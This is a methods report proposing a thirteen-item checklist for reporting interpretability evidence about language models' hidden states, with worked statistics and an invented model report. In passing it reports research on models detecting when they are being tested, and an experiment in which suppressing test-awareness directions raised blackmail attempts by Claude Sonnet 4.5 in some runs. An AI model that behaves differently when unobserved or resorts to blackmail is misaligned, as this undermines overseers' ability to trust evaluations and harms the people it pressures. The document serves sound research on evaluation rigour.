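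Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* that repeated measurements from one pipeline are not independent evidence just because there are many of them. Nanda reasons similarly about the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, which tend to agree about a model's awareness of being tested. He expects some agreement anyway, because both methods depend on how the model's embedding space is organised, but he still thinks the agreement supports each method somewhat.

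Findings support a conclusion more strongly when they are likely to be wrong for different reasons. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. The lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. None of these numbers is in the prompt, so the lens could not have copied them from there. In patching experiments, the intermediate results affected the answer at the same depths, even when the researchers estimated the directions without the lens. An error in the lens would be unlikely to produce that match.

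Even independent findings support only the requirement they test. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident of content, 80% confident of reliance given content, 80% confident of share given both, and 80% confident of fit given the other three. The probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Further probes test only content, so even if they made the researcher certain of it, the probability would rise only to about 0.51.

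## What a report of internal evidence should contain

Readers can judge what a finding about a hidden state supports only if the researchers say exactly what they did, including what did not work. None of the guidelines compared below for reporting studies of language models covers everything that can mislead in evidence about hidden states. The following checklist draws on them. "Existing" items follow a published recommendation, "adapted" items extend one to hidden states, and "new" items are those that none of these guidelines requires.

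1. **Claim:** the exact claim, its level, and the stronger claims that the evidence does not support (adapted).
2. **Model, prompts and site:** the model version and settings, the full prompts, and the layer and token position of every hidden state (existing).
3. **Choice of site:** how the researchers chose the site, and how many sites, directions and prompts they tried (adapted).
4. **Plan:** what they fixed before seeing the results, including the result that would have counted against the claim (existing).
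5. **Text-only baseline:** the score of a reader that sees the text but not the activations (existing).
6. **Controls:** comparisons suited to the kind of evidence (adapted).
7. **Edit sizes:** how far the real edits and the control edits each move the activation (new).
8. **Effect sizes:** the size of each effect, with an interval that treats related prompts as related (existing).
9. **Positive control and power:** whether the method finds something known to be there, and how large an effect the test could detect (adapted).
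10. **Failed analyses:** everything that crashed, found nothing or dropped out, with numbers (existing).
11. **Surviving alternatives:** the other explanations that still fit the results (existing).
12. **Independence:** the data, directions and assumptions that supposedly separate methods have in common (new).
13. **Code and data:** enough to recompute every figure, including the result for each prompt (existing).

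### The claim and what it is about

The claim comes first because its level determines which other items matter most. For example, edit sizes are needed for a claim that replacing the state changes the answer, but not for a claim that Texas is decodable at some site.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a simpler division. Researchers would state in the abstract whether their claim is causal. If it is, they would list the assumptions behind it in the main text, with how each could be tested or refuted and how the conclusion would change if it failed. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch did not open a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu found no section of this kind in any of ten papers they audited. They report the same for a larger set of thirty, but the coders for that set read only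 titles, abstracts and other metadata, which cannot show what the full texts contain.

A paper often makes claims at several levels, so *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) assesses the evidence for each claim and setting separately and does not give a paper one overall score.

The model version matters because a direction belongs to one set of weights and may mean nothing in the next release. Many papers are vague about this. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of published evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) notes in its checklist that the names companies use for access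 to their models can change over time, so even an exact product name may not identify the version.

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026), which describes a workspace for inspecting a model's reasoning, lists what to record about a hidden state, including the model checkpoint, the run, the preceding text, the layer and token positions, and the analysis procedure. For a verbalizer, the record also needs the verbalizer's version and the question it received.

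### Choices made along the way

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations still correlated with whether the review was positive.

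Searching for the best site can produce the same error. Suppose researchers test a probe at each of 64 sites on 100 yes-or-no examples, and no site carries the property. The probes would average 50%, but if their errors were independent, the best one would typically score about 62%. Researchers should therefore report the number of sites, show how the scores vary across layers, as Barez and colleagues recommend, and test the chosen site on examples not used to choose it.

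People forget how many tests they ran, so a log is more reliable than memory. *CONFIRM*, by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), is a system that determines which findings an AI agent may report from brain scans. It corrects for the largest of three counts: the tests the agent declared, the tests in its log, and the tests it ran.

A written plan separates predictions from explanations that researchers devised after seeing the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends such plans for AI research, where publication venues do not require them, but accepts that they can make projects longer and more stressful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, provides a useful minimum. The developer must state which results would have significantly changed the conclusion. For full credit, the report must also say whether the developer registered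 this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

Mahale followed this approach in the study of circuits in GPT-2 small. Before the main run, Mahale drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also recorded every departure from the plan in a file that allowed additions but no deletions, noting whether each decision came before or after seeing the affected result. Of 18,480 planned combinations of settings, 2,640 never ran because one method crashed, and another 8,279 produced no circuit. The headline figure of 73.2% disagreement therefore comes from 41% of the planned combinations. One scoring method accounts for 52% of those, compared with 25% in the original design.

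Few papers report in detail what went wrong. *Rigor in AI* (2025) warns that unpublished negative results and unusually good examples make a field look more advanced than it is. A short appendix on what failed would often be enough. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), which is about language models in social science, recommends summarizing the other models, prompts and settings that researchers explored.

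### Baselines, controls and edit sizes

Conklin and North propose that any tool that shows users a model's internal states be compared with a text-only baseline, like the one Li and colleagues used for verbalizers. They cite CHIVE, a study in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave if its circumstances changed. None of the interpretability techniques in the study improved the agents' predictions.

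The right control depends on the kind of evidence. The pairings below are this report's own, based on the failures in the experiments described so far.

| Evidence | Minimum control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Random labels, and the same probe on an untrained network | The probe memorised examples, or needs nothing the model learned |
| Readout into words | An activation from another text on the same topic | The tool guesses from the topic |
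| Latent reasoning | The same number of filler steps | Extra computation accounts for the gain |
| Substitution test | An identity-scrambled edit of the same size | Any edit of this general kind would do |
| Stated reasons | A neutral change of similar length in the prompt | Any change of wording alters the answer |
| Introspective report | A sham run, and a run with only the prompt altered | The model reports a change whatever happens, or reacts to anything unusual |

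A report can compare the trained model with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing it with a copy that has some blocks reset, or with a partly trained checkpoint. These comparisons are more demanding, because a partly trained model may already have learned simple facts about word use that an untrained one lacks.

A report should list edit sizes separately because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a control was too weak. Readers can discount the one passing result in Eftekharizadeh's study only because the study reported the sizes of both the real and the scrambled edits.

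### Intervals and power

Prompts that differ only in wording do not count as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four wordings each and gets 80% right. If all 400 answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from 76% to 84%. If the model always gets all four wordings of a question right or all four wrong, there are only 100 independent observations, and the interval runs from 72% to 88%. Researchers usually correct for this with a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculate the result.

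Pairwise comparisons make the problem much worse. Mahale's 7,561 analyses form more than 28 million pairs, and treating them as independent would have made the interval about forty times too narrow. Mahale resampled the analyses instead, which gave an interval of 72.5% to 73.8%.

When a test finds nothing, readers need to know what it could have detected. CONFIRM withholds a finding unless the planned design had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect whose size the researchers chose beforehand. A positive control complements this power calculation, because even a test with thousands of prompts can't detect an effect if the researchers patched the wrong token.

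### Rival explanations and shared errors

A claim about a mechanism is easier to assess if the report also lists rival explanations. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends stating what the evidence rules out and what remains compatible with it. For the swap that produced "Sacramento", the remaining explanations would include that the swap directly made the model more likely to output that word.

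Mahale measures what share of defensible analyses produce the same explanation. The study's loosest threshold for filing an explanation with a regulator is 80%, and the most common explanation came from 41.1% of analyses. Using the same scoring metric increased agreement more than standardizing any other single choice, but two randomly chosen analyses with the same metric still disagreed 59.4% of the time.

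A report that cites agreement between two methods in support of a claim should also name what the methods share. Conklin and North point out that tools for reading a model may share training data, biases or assumptions about decoding. For example, a patch along a probe's direction cannot independently confirm that the probe found the right direction.

### What existing proposals cover

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence about reasoning into three levels. At Level 0, researchers report only whether the final answers are correct. At Level 1, they also publish the written steps but do not test them. At Level 2, they check the steps and summarise the results with two rates. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps per solution, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is valid. If one solution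 has three valid steps out of four and another has four out of four, the step validity rate is 0.875 and the verified solution rate is 0.5.

A model could find an answer without writing any steps, then write a flawless derivation and get full marks at Level 2. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also measuring how often targeted edits to the steps change the answer as expected. This measure should be required for any claim that the model relied on its written steps. Their levels do not cover hidden states, which they consider impractical as a general basis for evaluation because outsiders often cannot access them.

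Conklin and North cover hidden states. They distinguish generated reasoning, features and attribution graphs, interventions, readouts into words, and introspective reports, and they state a limit for each. For example, an intervention tests an effect only within a specified contrast. These distinctions are sound, and their measurement record is the most precise available. But they aim to design an interface, so they set no requirements for how researchers choose a site or match the sizes of edits.

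General checklists are strongest on the second item. GUIDE-LLM has 14 core items for research that uses language models. They include the model's identity, settings and prompts, as well as the entries on personal data and competing interests in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026). Researchers could complete the whole list without mentioning a hidden state. REFORMS is for science based on machine learning in general, and *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) describes it as a checklist with eight modules. The modules on matters such as data quality and preprocessing are useful for training a probe but do not cover donors or edits. Gringras and Salahshoor's 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, is for tests of what models can do.

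*EVALUATION CARDS*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), collects published information about benchmarks and scores. It flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and notes who reported a score and whether scores are comparable. It is good at exposing gaps in evaluation reports, but a benchmark score is evidence about a model's behaviour, not about the internal state behind that behaviour.

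Barez and colleagues give the best short list of recommendations for probes alone. They recommend control tasks, the simplest probe that works, a causal follow-up, results for every layer, a clear distinction between what a representation encodes and what it causes, and a check that findings hold across random seeds and data splits. They treat probing mainly as a way to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

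The most useful ideas for verbalizers come from neuroscience. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review attempts to reconstruct pictures that people imagine from their brain activity. Nobody else can see the imagined picture, and an image generator can turn very little information into something convincing. Other researchers even obtained convincing pictures from randomised brain data, by generating many and keeping the best. The ten-item checklist in the review therefore includes a fixed rule for how many pictures to generate and which to show. It also includes a comparison with the wrong brain signal:

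Λ = average score with the real signal − average score with a mismatched signal

The same calculation works for a verbalizer. Suppose its descriptions of a text are right 70% of the time when it is given the activation from that text, 60% when given one from another text on the same topic, and 30% when given one from a text on a different topic. Λ is 40 percentage points when compared with the different-topic activation and 10 when compared with the same-topic one, so most of the apparent success comes from recognising the topic.

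Zhang, Liang and Zhou's list has no items on interventions or statistical power, so it suits readouts better than substitution tests. They tried it on ten studies, none of which reported every applicable item in a form that others could check. They scored the studies in a single round and added six of the list's ten items during it.

### Reports from AI laboratories

Developers disclose little even about how they produce ordinary test scores. Reuel and colleagues looked at results that both a developer and an outside party had reported, and found that developers filled in 0.0% of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, while outside parties filled in 16.6%.

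The parts of Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema quotes do better on the first item of the checklist, because the audit's scoring scale includes claim levels. But readings alone cannot establish the claims that the upper half of the scale implies. The missing estimate of the effect on behaviour, which cheema objects to, falls under the eighth item.

Comparing models also requires the number of transcripts behind each percentage. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by 7 points in awareness of being tested (43% against 36%). With 100 independent transcripts per model, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −6 to 20 points, so there might be no difference. With 1,000, it would run from about 3 to 11 points.

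A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, has little room for all thirteen items. It could still give four numbers for each internal state it mentions: how often the reading occurs in tests, how often it occurs in ordinary use, how much behaviour changes when researchers remove the state, and how much behaviour changes after a control edit. This would not require new methods, because Anthropic's researchers have published all four kinds of number, or close equivalents, for individual experiments.

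### A model report

The following report describes an invented study of an invented model. Researchers ask whether the model represents the US state that contains a given city when the model names that state's capital.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | A linear probe can decode the state at this site. Replacing that part of the activation changes the answer. The study does not show that the model relies on it in unedited runs. |
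| 2. Model, prompts and site | Example-8B, version 1.2, 32 layers, most likely token at each step. Four wordings of the question, in full in the appendix. Layer 14, last token of the city's name. |
| 3. Choice of site | Best of 64 sites (32 layers, two token positions) on 24 cities that appear in no other part of the study. |
| 4. Plan | Public plan, dated before the test. The substitution claim fails unless the real edit beats the scrambled one by more than 10 points at the lower end of the 95% interval. |
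| 5. Text-only baseline | A probe on the input vectors for the city's name: 20 of 96 prompts (21%). |
| 6. Controls | Probe with shuffled labels: 8 of 96 (8%, equal to chance). Probe on an untrained network: 14 of 96 (15%). Scrambled edit: 11 of 120 pairs (9%). |
| 7. Edit sizes | Median movement, as a share of the activation's length: 31% for real edits, 30% for scrambled edits. |
| 8. Effect sizes | Probe: 83 of 96 prompts (86%, interval 76% to 95%). Real edit: the capital of the donor's state in 74 of 120 pairs (62%, interval 50% to 73%). Advantage over the scrambled edit: 52.5 points (41 to 64). All intervals resample whole cities. |
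| 9. Positive control and power | Replacing the whole activation: 106 of 120 pairs (88%). In simulations, a true advantage of 30 points met the criterion about 90% of the time. |
| 10. Failed analyses | The same edit at the prompt's last token changed 4 of 120 answers. Replacing the whole activation there changed only 5, so that test says little about the state. |
| 11. Surviving alternatives | The edit may make a capital's name more likely without any lookup. It may also use a dormant pathway. |
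| 12. Independence | None. The edit uses the probe's directions, which come from the same 72 training cities. |
| 13. Code and data | Code, prompts, city lists, activations and the result for every prompt. |

The donor prompts in this study ask for the state's largest city. The researchers chose twelve states whose largest city is not the capital, so an edit that only copied the donor's answer would fail. As with the Dallas swap, repeating the edit on questions about the largest city would test the first remaining alternative explanation.

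The 62% is the share of pairs in which an edit redirected the answer. It does not measure how often the model's ordinary answers depend on the state.

### Three claims reworded

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to describe what they measured and to avoid human terms unless they are helpful and necessary. Its example of a phrase to avoid is "LLMs have anxiety". Adding "may" does not solve the problem. When Joshi and colleagues rated the wording of published claims, they put "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes" but recorded less confidence in the rating.

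If the only evidence for "The model knows it is being tested" is a readout, the report should instead say "The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations mention a test" and give the rates of such mentions in tests and in ordinary use. The Jacobian-lens experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports a stronger claim: "Removing the directions for words such as 'fake' and 'fictional' raised attempts at blackmail from 0 to 13 in 180 runs."

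Ghosh's results support the statement that a linear probe's readings correlate with the persona's answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but that the probe's direction accounts for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect on those answers. They don't support the broader claim that the model has an internal sense of truth that guides its answers.

"The model's written reasoning cites the laboratory values" is a better statement than "The model's reasoning shows how it reached the diagnosis." Researchers who also varied the prompt can add what they found, for example that leaving out the patient's sex lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 50% to 40%, although the reasoning almost never mentioned this detail.

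A carefully worded report can still give its finding a vivid name, as long as it says what the name refers to. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose money. Most of the models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Marks and Vollberg call this "silicon gain amplification" and specify that the name refers to the reported feelings, not to any experience. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the sums of money did, so it would be wrong to say that the models chose according to how they felt.

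### Box-ticking and closed weights

Any checklist carries the risk that people will fill it in without thinking. In Zhang, Liang and Zhou's scoring, a tick for the mismatched-signal item means that a study reported such a control, whether or not the control was good. Gao and colleagues could have ticked a box for controls in their substitution study, although the controls they used, zeros and random vectors, were poor comparisons for the swap they made.

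The best way to keep authors from filling in a checklist by rote is to require numbers instead of ticks. An entry such as "scrambled edit of the same size: 9%, real edit: 62%" lets readers judge the evidence for themselves, while "control edit: yes" gives them almost no information. Lin and Liu add that reviewers should look for substance, such as what would refute an assumption. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines developed through continuous collaborative reviewing, which might also keep a checklist from becoming a fixed routine.

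Rules that researchers fix in advance can work better than judgement. Wei and colleagues constructed 150 claims about brain scans with deliberate flaws, such as groups scanned mostly at different sites. Systems that relied on language models as judges or on simple rules of thumb accepted 23% to 38% of them, while CONFIRM, which checks claims against fixed requirements, accepted at most 3%. The comparison is somewhat favorable to CONFIRM, because most of the flaws violate the requirements it checks. CONFIRM also recovered no more than 61% of the claims that the literature supports, so strict rules can miss well-supported claims.

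Checklists also take a lot of work to complete. Reuel and colleagues designed their cards to be useful even when incomplete, noting that researchers have never widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. CONFIRM offers three standards of increasing strictness. Similar tiers would suit work on hidden states. A report on an exploratory probe could include just the claim, model, site, baseline, controls and effect size, while a report offered as evidence that a model is safe to release should include all thirteen items.

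The other objection is that nobody outside the company can check a claim about a model with closed weights. Nwadike and colleagues see this as a reason to evaluate written reasoning instead. But written reasoning omits influences that hidden states may reveal, and companies will keep using internal evidence in their audits, so it is better to make that evidence as easy to check as possible.

Most of the checklist does not require access to the weights. A company can publish its prompts, the result for each prompt, its control runs and the number of sites it tried. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code calculated from the plan's contents that would make any later change obvious. CONFIRM computes one for every analysis. The hash does not prove that the company had only one plan, so a third party should hold the full list of plans.

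Checking the activations themselves still requires access to the model. Conklin and North recommend controlled access for researchers, starting with open-weight models. Services already exist that let outsiders observe and edit these models' activations remotely. Repeating a company's closed-model experiment on an open model tests whether the method works but cannot confirm what the company found in its own model. To confirm that, an outside researcher would have to choose some of the prompts and controls and have the company run them.
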